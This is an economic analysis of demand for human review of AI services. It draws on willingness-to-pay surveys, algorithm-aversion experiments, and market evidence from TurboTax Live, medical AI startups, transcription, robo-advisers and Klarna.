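| AI approved by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11 |

The baseline for the AI performance figures is an AI that is worse than a general practitioner. A company might therefore attract more patients by improving a weak AI than by hiring a clinician, if patients believe its accuracy claims. It can also spread the cost of a better model over all its customers, as with stability control in cars.

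The results are averages over all combinations of features, so they do not show whether people still wanted the clinician when the AI was better than a specialist, which is the case that matters most for the future of human review. Some respondents may also have wanted the clinician for reassurance, since they were told only that one would be present.

Professionals seem to give accuracy even more weight. In another study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals valued keeping accuracy at its current level as much as saving 111 minutes, and keeping the AI in an assisting role as much as saving 32 minutes.

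### Someone to blame, someone to talk to

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, found that who was responsible for a decision influenced their choices more than any other feature. It accounted for 31.5% of the total weight, compared with 27.7% for whether the AI could explain itself. People preferred doctors to keep responsibility for treatment decisions, but the survey did not include a price.

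This could create demand for a professional's signature. It is less certain to create demand for a careful check, because customers can still blame a doctor who signs without reading the file. A guarantee against losses could also satisfy some of these customers without a human involved.

The tuberculosis patients also highly valued contact. They would pay 18 yuan a month for video instead of text and images, close to the 23 yuan they would pay for health workers to confirm the AI's results.

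A general liking for human work seems to be a weak source of demand. In *Creative destruction* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann ran a market for computer games with 1,025 American participants. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and AI designed other games on its own. Buyers tried each game, then bid between $0 and $1 to play it for at least another minute instead of a basic version. A randomly drawn price decided whether they bought it.

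Buyers who did not know who had designed the games bid 6.8 cents more on average for those designed by AI alone. Among buyers who were told, the difference was 6.0 cents, not a statistically significant change. These buyers had noticed the labels, since they later recalled them correctly for 93% of games. *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?* (Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also found that revealing a human maker had no effect for functional products or highly creative ones.

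These results do not rule out demand for human review. Buyers had already played the game when they made their bids, so they could judge its quality for themselves and learned little more from the label. Customers can't judge a tax return that way, so a label stating that an accountant checked it is useful to them if they believe it. But customers probably won't pay much extra when a company advertises its human staff without claiming a better or safer result.

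### Who would go without a review?

People with less money are generally willing to pay less for the same protection. In the medical imaging survey, 52% of patients of high socioeconomic status would pay extra for AI to check their scans, compared with 28% of those of low status. The AI would be looking for a doctor's mistakes, which is the reverse of human review, but the difference in what people can afford should be similar. Among the tuberculosis patients, those with higher incomes cared less about price and more about having a physician involved.

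Viscusi and Aldy estimated that when income rises by 10%, the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death rises by about 5% to 6%. If the same pattern holds for human review, and a person on a median income would pay $12 for it, someone on half that income would pay about $8.20 and someone on twice that income about $17.60. At a price of $9, everyone with less than about 59% of the median income would go without, even if a review would catch as many errors for them.

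How much people will pay for human review depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the protection. A poorer customer may offer less for it even when an error would hurt them more. Losing a $500 tax refund may annoy a well-paid customer but leave a poorer one unable to pay the rent. Selling review at a single price can therefore leave out people who would suffer most from an error.

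Some people would decline a human check for reasons other than money. Among tuberculosis patients, women and the better educated were less keen than others on having a physician check the AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the educated patients may have doubted that the extra staff would help much. They may be right if their cases are simple and the AI is good.

People should also be willing to pay more when more is at stake, and the difference between $79 for radiation therapy and $6 a month for tuberculosis care fits that idea. But Australians are richer than the Chinese patients, and the two surveys described different services, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the stakes.

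Other evidence suggests that what people will pay depends only loosely on the harm a mistake could do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports what people said they would pay each month for AI agents in different parts of life. The median was $8.99 for work, $5 each for medicine, personal finance and household management, and $2 for mental health. These amounts are for the AI itself, not for a human reviewer. A human check may look expensive by comparison, since a single $9 review costs more than the median respondent would pay for a month of medical help from AI.

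If customers misjudge the stakes, some with simple cases will buy a review they hardly need, while others with a lot to lose will decline one. A company could reduce this problem by telling customers which cases are risky, but it would have to be able to identify them and be willing to admit that its AI may be wrong.

Many people would prefer someone else to pay. In the imaging survey, 85% of patients thought that medical insurance should cover an AI check for diseases that might otherwise go undetected, far more than would pay extra themselves. If an insurer paid for human review, its poorer members would get it too. An insurer also sees thousands of claims, so it could judge better than a single patient whether the reviewers catch enough errors to justify their cost.

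## Does distrust of algorithms keep people paying for humans?

Some people choose a human's judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as accurate, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. If this aversion is common and lasting, companies could keep selling human review even after AI improves so much that reviewers catch very few errors. Experiments have found strong aversion in some settings and the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation, in others. In a field experiment, bank customers were more willing to follow an AI's advice when a human was involved, but apparently not because they expected the human to improve the advice.

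### Losing faith after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments with nearly 2,400 participants. In one task, participants played a university admissions officer and used real applications to predict how well business students had done. In the other, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's, usually their own.

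Before choosing, some participants saw how the model had performed, some saw how the human had performed, and others saw both or neither. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model beat the human. Even that 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, a difference that was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

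In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model (3.04 out of 5) than in their own predictions (2.70). Among those who had watched the model, confidence in it was only 2.49. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human, so an algorithm may have to seem better than a person before people will rely on it.

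In these experiments, people turned against the algorithm because they saw it make mistakes. A customer with an unreviewed tax return may not hear of an error for years, so nothing would prompt them to look for a human. This aversion should therefore create more demand for humans in services whose errors are obvious, such as hotel booking by chatbot, than in services whose errors stay hidden and do more harm.

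### A small amount of control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people accept an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they can change its answers. Participants predicted how students ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and knew that the algorithm was off by 17.5 points on average. When they could not change its estimates, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points.

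The amount of control hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they could not change its estimates. The share was 71% when they could adjust the estimates by up to 10 points, 71% with five points and 68% with two. People allowed two points adjusted the estimates by only 1.33 points on average, which is tiny compared with the model's typical error.

In the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues let one group change ten of the model's twenty estimates by any amount. This group chose the model far more often than people who could not change its estimates, but the group's predictions were no more accurate.

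These participants corrected the algorithm themselves, with nobody reviewing it for them. An AI company could give customers the same feeling of control with an edit button, which costs almost nothing per customer. A tax service that lets people change a few spending categories might ease much of their discomfort without employing an accountant, even if their changes didn't affect the return's accuracy.

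### When people prefer the algorithm

In *Algorithm appreciation*, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that participants followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for numerical estimates, forecasts and even predictions of romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also note that earlier results were mixed. For example, people had relied more on friends than on recommendation software when choosing books, films and jokes.

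Two other studies from 2019 suggested that the type of task matters. Castelo and co-authors found that people trust algorithms less with subjective tasks than with objective ones. Longoni and co-authors found that patients resisted AI in medicine and worried that it would overlook what was unusual about them.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants, offers a way to reconcile these findings. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not need to be tailored to them. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.50 means that the average rating of AI is lower than about 69% of the ratings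 of humans.

On this account, Logg's participants liked the algorithm because they were making impersonal estimates and had not watched it fail, while Dietvorst's participants began to doubt their algorithm's ability after seeing it make mistakes. A patient may believe that AI is very good at diagnosis and still want a doctor who will consider their own case. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

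The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports the four combinations separately. The table gives the size of the preference in standard deviations, excluding eight extreme results.

| | Little need for personal treatment | Personal treatment needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | AI preferred by 0.27 | Human preferred by 0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | Human preferred by 0.47 | Human preferred by 0.36 |

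As AI improves, people should stop wanting a human for impersonal tasks such as transcription. But where people wanted personal treatment, they preferred humans about as strongly whether they thought AI was more or less capable. Better AI might therefore do little to reduce demand for doctors. Tax returns and tenancy agreements are harder to classify, because one customer may see a tax return as a calculation while another may want it to reflect their own unusual circumstances.

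The newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, so nearly all of the experiments took place before people had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can ask about a customer's situation and respond to the answers.

### Advice from chatbots, with and without a label

People often prefer an AI's advice to a human's when they do not know who wrote it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which a total of 288 people living in the UK read answers to legal problems in traffic, planning and property law. Participants who were not told the source were significantly more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment found the same.

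Other participants then tried to tell the AI's advice from the lawyers' and did better than chance. Schneiders and colleagues measured how willing people were to act on the advice, not whether it was correct, and they warn of too much trust in language models. A customer who finds a wrong answer convincing has little reason to pay someone to check it.

In medicine, too, readers judging only the text often preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' for both quality and empathy, according to a comparison by Ayers and co-authors that Schneiders and colleagues cite. But labels can reverse this preference: in a study by Reis and co-authors, people who were told that AI had been involved rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic than advice from a human alone, even if a physician had supervised the AI. In a study by Riedl and co-authors, 1,183 participants most preferred a human doctor,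 then a doctor assisted by AI, then AI alone.

Adding a doctor's review should therefore make an AI service more attractive, at least to customers who know that the basic version uses AI alone. But customers who compare the reviewed version with an ordinary doctor's appointment may see it as second best. Sellers may then struggle to charge much for review if an ordinary appointment costs only a little more.

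Surveys from the past few years also suggest that people want both AI and humans. Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI* reports that 52% of Americans prefer to talk with a human for financial advice, while 10% would choose an AI tool alone. Half of Americans also expect that managing money without AI will soon feel outdated, according to research by the financial technology company Plaid, reported in Fortune (2026). These answers are compatible, since someone may want software to watch their spending and a person to discuss retirement with. But a preference for talking to a human is weak evidence of whether anyone should check the software's work.

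Fortune also reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in which more than half of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work manually. The survey is weak evidence about customers, because employees don't pay for the tools, may dislike a particular tool, and may worry about their jobs.

### A banker with the final say

The best direct test of what a human adds to an AI service comes from a large German savings bank. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave real customers advice about investing in personal loans. Some received advice from the AI alone, while others received it from a banker who used the AI but had the final say on the advice.

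Yang and colleagues trained the AI on more than a million past loans, and its predictions of whether a loan would default were right 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave final recommendations. The bankers earned money for being right. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time, so they were not just approving its recommendations. But their changes did not make the recommendations significantly more or less accurate.

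Research assistants then recruited 137 customers at two branches. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. At least one customer in ten was to receive the real outcome of one decision. Yang and colleagues randomly divided the customers into three groups, and 130 people gave usable answers:

- 45 received the AI's advice and knew that it came from AI.
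- 42 received the bankers' advice and knew that a banker had worked with AI.
- 43 received the same advice as the second group but heard only about the banker.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences between customers and advice, a banker's involvement raised the share of decisions that matched the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer loans, though the latter was not statistically significant.

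Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in how much customers followed advice from a banker and an AI together compared with advice from a banker alone. If customers believed that the banker and the AI would catch each other's mistakes, they should have followed the joint advice more.

A 2024 online experiment with 87 usable participants tested the explanation further. Everyone received identical advice, and both groups were told that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it 7 percentage points more, after adjustments, when a banker had worked with the AI. They did so even though, before learning who their adviser was, they had guessed that bankers were right significantly less than 70% of the time and that AI was right close to 70% of the time.

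Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker worked mainly as an emotional cue. Participants who were unsure of their own decisions felt more comfortable relying on a person, and those who reported more of this emotional trust followed the advice more. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the study did not assign emotional trust at random and measured it with only two questions, after participants had made their decisions.

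The comfort helped customers because the advice was fairly good. Seven of the ten recommendations were right in each version, and Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker involved ended up with about 45% more money. That estimate uses logarithms, which weight large losses heavily, and covers only ten loans, so another set of loans could produce a very different figure. Yang and colleagues warn that a banker's involvement would also make bad advice more persuasive.

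If human review mostly reassures people, companies have a good reason to keep a human reviewer but much less reason to make the review thorough. The bankers spent about a minute assessing each of ten loans, and the bank gave the same advice on each loan to every customer in a group. A bank could use one such review for thousands of customers at almost no cost per person.

### Why clients stay with a robo-adviser

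The savings-bank experiment measured reactions during a single visit. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) followed clients of a robo-adviser, a service that uses software to manage people's investments, between 2014 and 2018. Vanguard, a large American investment company, owned the service and also gave each client a human adviser, who explained what the software was doing and helped with matters such as tax and estate planning.

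Vanguard assigned new clients to advisers according to workload, which made the matching close to random. This let Greig and colleagues compare clients whose advisers had a good record of keeping other clients with those whose advisers had a poor record. In calm markets, the first group was about 23% less likely to quit the service. The difference was larger in turbulent markets.

Greig and colleagues explain the results with a model of how clients learn. A client forms an estimate of how much extra return the service will earn them, and updates it after each period:

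new estimate = old estimate + w × (latest result − old estimate)

The more confident the client is in the old estimate, the smaller the weight w. The client quits if the new estimate falls below the extra return they need to make up for the discomfort of dealing with an algorithm.

Suppose a client expects an AI service to do 2% better than the alternative and will stay only if that estimate is at least 1%. The service then does 6% worse. A client who is uncertain about the software might give this result a weight of one half, which lowers the estimate to −2%, and the client leaves. If an adviser has explained the software well enough to reduce the weight to one tenth, the estimate falls only to 1.2% and the client stays. A good human adviser can therefore keep clients with an AI service through a bad period without changing what the AI does.

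Clients also become more confident as they gain experience, so this benefit should shrink over time. As expected, experienced clients reacted less to market turbulence, whoever their adviser was. But in ordinary conditions, the better advisers still made experienced clients about 21% less likely to quit. Greig and colleagues take this as evidence that clients still dislike an algorithm even after they know how well it performs.

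This is the best evidence here that discomfort can last, but the lower quitting rate has other possible causes. Every client had an adviser, so the study compares better advisers with worse ones, not having an adviser with having none. A good adviser might keep clients just as well at a firm that used no algorithm, by giving useful tax advice or being pleasant to talk to. Every client had also signed up for a service that included a person, so people happy with software alone may have gone elsewhere.

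Even if the advisers did relieve discomfort with the software, they explained the portfolio it managed and did not oversee the software itself. Brookings describes access to a human adviser at such services as a way to attract people who do not yet trust algorithms alone. A company that offers human contact for this reason could reduce it once its customers are used to the software.

### Is the aversion fading?

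The average preference for humans over AI has become much smaller over the past decade. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. Across all years, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans by 0.21 standard deviations. The table uses the paper's detailed results to compare studies from two periods. Negative numbers mean people favoured humans.

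| Type of response | 2015–2019 | From 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What people thought of the AI, such as its competence | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| How they felt about it | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| What they did or intended to do | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |

In the newer studies, people no longer judged AI to be less competent on average, but they still felt somewhat worse about it and were somewhat less willing to use it. This fits the savings-bank experiment, in which customers followed a banker without believing that bankers were more accurate.

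The trend may not continue, and part of it may not be real. The newer experiments covered different tasks and technologies from the older ones, so attitudes towards any given service may have changed less than the averages have. The studies end in 2023, too early to show much about today's AI. Most asked people to react to written descriptions, and 88% of the results came from experiments in which participants' choices had no real consequences for them. Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion tends to be smaller in more realistic studies.

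The preference for humans still varied widely between services, from 0.45 standard deviations in law and public safety and 0.40 in social welfare to 0.19 in healthcare and 0.12 in business operations. Aversion to algorithms in healthcare was no stronger than average, which is surprising because researchers often use medicine as an example of it. People showed only slightly more aversion in subjective tasks than in objective ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so Castelo's distinction may matter less than it first appeared.

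People preferred humans to AI by 0.28 standard deviations when the AI had extensive autonomy, but by only 0.05 when its autonomy was limited. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, reports that trust rises considerably when consumers feel they can override AI or opt out. This could support demand for a human who can stop the AI, but customers may be satisfied with being able to reject its answers themselves.

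People also preferred human experts to AI by 0.27, but showed no preference between AI and non-experts. A company probably can't satisfy customers who are averse to AI with just any employee. It may need a licensed accountant or a doctor, whose time costs more than a support agent's, although a brief appearance by an expert might be enough.

### What would reassurance sell for?

None of the main aversion experiments charged participants extra for the human. They show which adviser people prefer when both cost the same, not whether that preference is worth $9 to them. Yang and colleagues suggest that customers who make better decisions with a human involved may become willing to pay more over time, but they did not test this.

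A company that includes human review in its price can still benefit from the reassurance a human gives customers. Suppose an AI service's advice is worth an average of $50 to each customer who follows it, and a human's involvement raises the share who follow it by 15.5 percentage points, as at the savings bank. The human then adds an average of $7.75 in value per customer without correcting anything. That is less than the $9 cost of a nine-minute review but far more than the $1 cost of a one-minute review. Unless the other eight minutes catch errors worth an average of at least $8 per case, the company does best by having someone look briefly at each case.

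Price competition would push companies towards this kind of token human checking, since customers can rarely tell whether someone spent one minute on it or nine. Algorithm aversion could then preserve jobs in AI services without making the services much safer.

Habit may weaken even the demand for a token human, as it probably did for petrol attendants. People who ask a free chatbot about their lease get used to making decisions without a professional. Schneiders and colleagues cite a survey by Seabrooke and co-authors in which 45% of people said they were likely to use a language model for legal advice. The share was 58% for tenancy law and 25% for civil disputes. Many of these users will get correct answers from the AI. Those who get a wrong answer and never find out may lose their caution just as quickly.

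Visible failures could bring some of the demand back. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, and Vanguard's clients benefited most from a good adviser when markets were in turmoil. Both results suggest that customers most want a person after something has gone wrong. But they would have to pay for an add-on review before then, while the AI's answer looks fine. Algorithm aversion is therefore a better reason to expect companies to keep escalation, which lets a worried customer reach a person later, than to expect human checks on answers nobody has complained about.

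## What is happening in AI services that already sell the human separately?

In American tax preparation, the version with a human expert is growing fast while the cheaper software loses customers. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if price competition were stripping out human oversight. Medical AI services also sell access to a person, but their patients seem to pay mainly for things that only a doctor is allowed to do, such as prescribing. The record is more mixed in transcription, investment advice and customer support.

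### Tax returns with an expert attached

TurboTax, made by Intuit, is software that Americans use to prepare their own tax returns. For a higher price, customers can choose TurboTax Live, in which a tax expert either helps with the return and checks it or prepares all of it.

Live's revenue grew 37% in the year to July 2026 and its customer numbers grew 38%, according to Intuit's *Fourth-quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Remarks* (2026), so the growth came from more customers, not higher prices. In May, Intuit (2026) expected Live to bring in about 53% of TurboTax revenue, and its full-year results (Intuit, 2026) confirmed that share. The table uses these results to estimate revenue from the rest of TurboTax. The last column assumes that Live grows 15% and TurboTax as a whole grows 2.5%, in line with the company's forecasts of "mid-teens" and 2% to 3%.

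| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboTax Live revenue | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Other TurboTax revenue | $2.9 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Live's share | 41% | 53% | 59% |

Revenue outside Live fell by about 14%. That overstates how many customers left, because when someone switches from the software to Live, their whole payment is then counted as Live revenue. Total TurboTax returns fell by only 2%, from 39.9 million to 39.0 million. The number of customers who paid nothing fell from about 8 million to 7 million, while the number of paying online customers rose by about 2%.

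Even so, Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, said the company had lost good do-it-yourself customers to lower-cost providers and price was now the main reason people left TurboTax. Intuit plans to make the software cheaper in response. Estrada (2026), in *Intuit hits a record milestone of $20 billion in revenue*, reports that Intuit will accept less revenue per TurboTax customer to win more of them, and that Goodarzi was "personally dissatisfied" with the do-it-yourself business.

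So far, price competition has hurt the version without a human most. This fits Shaked and Sutton's theory that companies avoid price wars by offering different levels of quality. Many programs can fill in a tax form, so they compete on price, but a cheap rival can't match an expert as easily.

Cheap rivals could still hurt Live indirectly. More than three-quarters of the customers Live added in fiscal 2026 were upgrading from the do-it-yourself software. Live's customer count grew 38% that year, but without those upgrades it would have grown by less than 10%. A rival that attracts people with free software therefore also takes away some who would later have paid Intuit for an expert.

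### Why more taxpayers are paying for an expert

The simplest explanation is that people want someone to check their return. Many more of them chose the expensive option even though they had cheaper ones, and these were real purchases, so they aren't subject to the exaggeration found in surveys. But Live sells the check together with advice and, for some customers, preparation of the whole return. Customers who hand over all their documents may mainly be paying to avoid the paperwork. Intuit's results combine them with customers who prepared their own return and wanted an expert to look at it.

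Intuit may also have steered customers towards Live. Goodarzi said the company's do-it-yourself business had long relied on pricing and on "upgrading customers into higher-value offerings over time". TurboTax can suggest an expert when a customer hesitates over a question, after they have entered most of their details. StubHub sold more when it showed its fees at a similarly late stage. The number of Live customers who were new to Intuit grew by only 15%, and they had seen fewer offers inside the software.

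Steering would produce that gap, but so could customer satisfaction. Someone who has used TurboTax for years has their old returns there and may trust the company, so buying Live is easier than finding an accountant. Better evidence would be whether people who upgrade to Live buy it again the next year, once they know what the expert did for them.

Tax returns may also have become harder. In July 2025, Congress created new deductions for tips, overtime pay and other items, which taxpayers first claimed in the 2026 filing season. New rules could make people less sure of their own work. However, Intuit describes two years of strong upgrades, and the first year's filing season came before the new deductions existed, so harder returns probably help explain only the second year's growth.

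Finally, customers may want someone to be responsible. Goodarzi described the expert as someone "who reviews, signs and takes accountability" for the return, and said AI cannot replace this. Because Live sells the review and the signature together, we can't tell from its sales which one customers would miss more. If taxpayers care as much about responsibility as people in the Singapore survey of medical AI did, Intuit could shorten its reviews without losing many customers.

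The company wants each expert to handle more returns. It plans to use AI to "help experts serve more customers with greater efficiency", and it has promised investors wider profit margins even as more of its revenue comes from human expertise. Reviews could improve if AI takes over routine work and leaves experts more time for difficult judgements, but experts could also end up approving returns they have barely read. Live's sales figures would look the same in both cases for years.

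Real demand and steering probably both contributed to Live's growth. Intuit expects Live's revenue growth to slow from 37% to the mid-teens because fewer do-it-yourself customers will upgrade, which suggests it has already persuaded many of the most easily persuaded customers. But Live would still grow far faster than TurboTax as a whole, so Intuit has good reason to keep selling the expert.

TurboTax Live also looks cheap compared with an accountant, and in Bordalo and colleagues' model that comparison favours a reviewed return. Intuit estimates that tax preparation with a person's help makes up about 88% of the market TurboTax could serve, so many taxpayers probably make that comparison.

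### Free AI, then a doctor for $39

Medical AI companies have cut the price of the base product to zero. Doctronic's *Quality Care in Seconds, Pricing That Makes Sense* lists unlimited AI consultations as free and a visit with a human doctor at $39 or the patient's usual insurance copayment. An earlier listing, Product Hunt's *Doctronic AI Doctors + Human Doctors*, advertised the visit at $29, so the price of a visit has risen by about a third.

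Counsel Health, a rival, also offers its AI for free. Patients can add a doctor to the conversation for $29, which covers up to seven days of contact, or pay $199 a year for unlimited visits, according to Counsel Health's *Meet the doctor that's with you for life*. Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions* (2026) reported that the price was still $29 when the company expanded into new conditions.

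Larger and better-funded companies are making the doctor cheaper too. Users of Amazon's Health AI assistant can contact a clinician from One Medical, Amazon's clinic business. Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands agentic AI health assistant access gives Prime perks* reports that Amazon Prime members get up to five free consultations by message as an introductory offer and further ones cost $29. Lotus Health gives patients both the AI and the doctor for free and earns money from in-app sponsorships, according to HLTH's *Lotus Health AI Raises $35M Series A* (2026).

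| Service | AI chat | Human clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Free | $39 a visit, or an insurance copayment |
| Counsel Health | Free | $29 for up to seven days, or $199 a year |
| Amazon Health AI | Free | $29 by message, after up to five free for Prime members |
| Lotus Health | Free | Free, funded by sponsorships |

Lotus is the most surprising of these, because its doctors are there partly to oversee the AI. Health Tech World's *Lotus Health raises US$35m Series A* describes board-certified physicians who review the AI's guidance. So in at least one service, price competition has pushed the price of human review to zero without removing the reviewer. Like the petrol stations whose attendants brought in repair work, Lotus pays its staff with money from another source. But it had raised $41 million from investors by February 2026, so it doesn't yet have to show that sponsors can cover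 the cost.

Only a small share of Doctronic's visitors appear to pay for a doctor. Doctronic's *Round co-led by Abstract and Lightspeed follows 15× growth* (2026) reports more than 300,000 visitors a week and annualised revenue in eight figures, or at least $10 million. If $10 million came entirely from $39 visits, the company would sell about 4,900 a week, equal to 1.6% of its weekly visitors. At $50 million, the share would be about 8%.

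This estimate is very rough. The true share would be smaller if some of Doctronic's revenue comes from its work with health systems and employers rather than from visits, or if an insured visit brings in more than $39. But some of the 300,000 visitors may never have described a symptom, so the share of completed AI consultations that lead to a doctor could be larger.

People who don't buy a doctor's visit from the AI company may still consult a doctor elsewhere. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 81% of people who used AI for health questions took some action afterwards. Of those, 40% consulted a healthcare provider and 42% looked for more information to verify the answer. So about a third of all users consulted a provider, far more than the share of Doctronic's visitors who seem to buy a doctor's visit, although the two figures cover different groups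 and periods.

Many of those people presumably saw their usual doctor, whose advice their insurance may cover. So low sales of consultations with a company's own doctors don't prove that patients trust the AI's answers unchecked. But people who ask a doctor are probably more worried than those who don't, and 18% of those who acted said they had changed how they took their medication.

### A prescription or a check?

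Doctronic's home page offers a doctor to people who need "treatment, prescription, or doctor's note". The company does not advertise the $39 visit as a way to check whether the AI was right. Its *Licensed Human Doctors Available 24/7* lists jobs such as writing prescriptions, giving official diagnoses, ordering lab tests and arranging referrals, most of which need a licensed professional however good the AI is. *Doctronic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, likewise reports that the company earns revenue when patients need prescriptions, lab orders or referrals.

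A doctor has to decide whether a prescription is appropriate before writing it, so a patient who needs one often gets some review of the AI's advice too. If the AI suggested an antibiotic for a viral infection, a careful doctor would refuse. But patients the AI told to rest and drink water don't need a prescription, so they have much less reason to buy a visit. If they don't buy one and the advice was wrong, the doctor never sees the mistake.

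According to Sacra, physicians review a random sample of Doctronic's free chats, and the system sends patients with warning signs such as chest pain to a human doctor or an emergency room. The company thus pays for some checking of the AI itself. The visit it sells is mostly medical care, so its sales of visits are a poor measure of how much patients value human oversight.

The Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews some existing prescriptions for $4, could show whether patients buy $39 visits mainly because they need someone with the legal power to prescribe or because they want a doctor's judgement. If they mainly need the legal power, they should stop buying visits for any prescription that the AI may renew by itself, but many would go on paying $39 if they want a doctor's judgement.

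Counsel's service is closer to human review. The doctor joins the patient's conversation with the AI and can see what the AI said. The company suggests a visit for second opinions and "deeper insights" as well as for refills. But its 2026 expansion began with hair loss and sexual health, which doctors often treat with prescription drugs. Amazon's free consultations also cover hair loss and erectile dysfunction. Companies probably choose these conditions because patients know what they want and need a prescription to get it.

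Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health raises $25M series A, rolls out consumer chatbot* quotes Counsel Health's chief executive, Muthu Alagappan, as saying that one clinician can handle 15 to 20 visits an hour, or one every three to four minutes. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a visit uses $7.50 to $10 of the doctor's time and brings in $29, although the doctor may also have to answer questions over the next seven days. At that speed, human involvement can be profitable at a price many patients can afford, but the doctor has little time to look for something the AI failed to ask about.

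How patients pay also affects when the AI sends them to a doctor. When patients pay $29 a visit, Counsel earns more if its AI recommends doctors more often. Once a patient has paid $199 for the year, each further visit only adds to Counsel's costs. Health plans and employers, which also buy the service, want fewer expensive claims. In *Primary care for members that feels effortless*, Counsel Health tells health plans that it resolves 96% of issues "without escalation or claim submission". Counsel's own doctors may have resolved some of those cases, so the figure doesn't mean that 96% of patients saw no doctor.

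Alagappan argues that having a doctor available improves the AI's advice. He says chatbots without one often send patients to more expensive care than they need, because the companies want to avoid liability. If so, a $29 doctor could save everyone involved money, and insurers would have a good reason to keep paying for one.

### Transcription and investing

When AI is cheap and customers can easily see its mistakes, the human service can become more expensive, as it has in transcription. Rev's price for a transcript made by people has risen from about $1 a minute in the late 2010s to $1.99, far outpacing inflation.

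The price of AI transcription has fallen sharply. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that is free to download and use. In 2023, it began selling transcription to software developers for $0.006 a minute. An hour of audio costs 36 cents at that price, compared with $15 for Rev's AI and about $119 for Rev's human transcriptionists.

A higher price for the human version may mean that the market has shrunk to customers who need it. An hour of speech contains about 9,000 words. At the minimum accuracy Rev promises, the AI's transcript could have 450 wrong words and the human one 90. The customer pays about $104 more to avoid up to 360 errors, or 29 cents for each. That could be worth it for a court case or a television broadcast. A student with a recorded lecture can put up with the errors, and a journalist who needs two quotations can listen again and correct them. Most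 people who stop paying for human transcription probably lose little, because they can check the transcript themselves.

The price of access to a human adviser has also risen in investment services. Betterment, an American robo-adviser, charges 0.25% of a customer's savings a year for software alone. The fee for its plan with human advisers had risen from 0.40% to 0.65% by 2025. For someone with $100,000, the minimum for that plan, the extra cost of an adviser rose from $150 to $400 a year. At Vanguard, which runs much larger services of both kinds, the difference in 2025 was about $150 a year on the same amount.

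The services that closed in this market had no advisers. JPMorgan shut its automated investing service in 2024, and Goldman Sachs passed its automated accounts to Betterment the same year. A 0.25% fee on a $10,000 account brings in $25 a year, which may not cover the cost of finding the customer. Clients with more money can pay for an adviser, and the study of Vanguard's clients found that advisers help to keep them. But people with small accounts often get only software, and even advisers don't usually check the software's trades.

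### Where companies cut the human

Companies have replaced human work most openly in customer support. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as before and the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from eleven minutes to under two.

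In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Many commentators took this as proof that replacing support agents with AI had failed.

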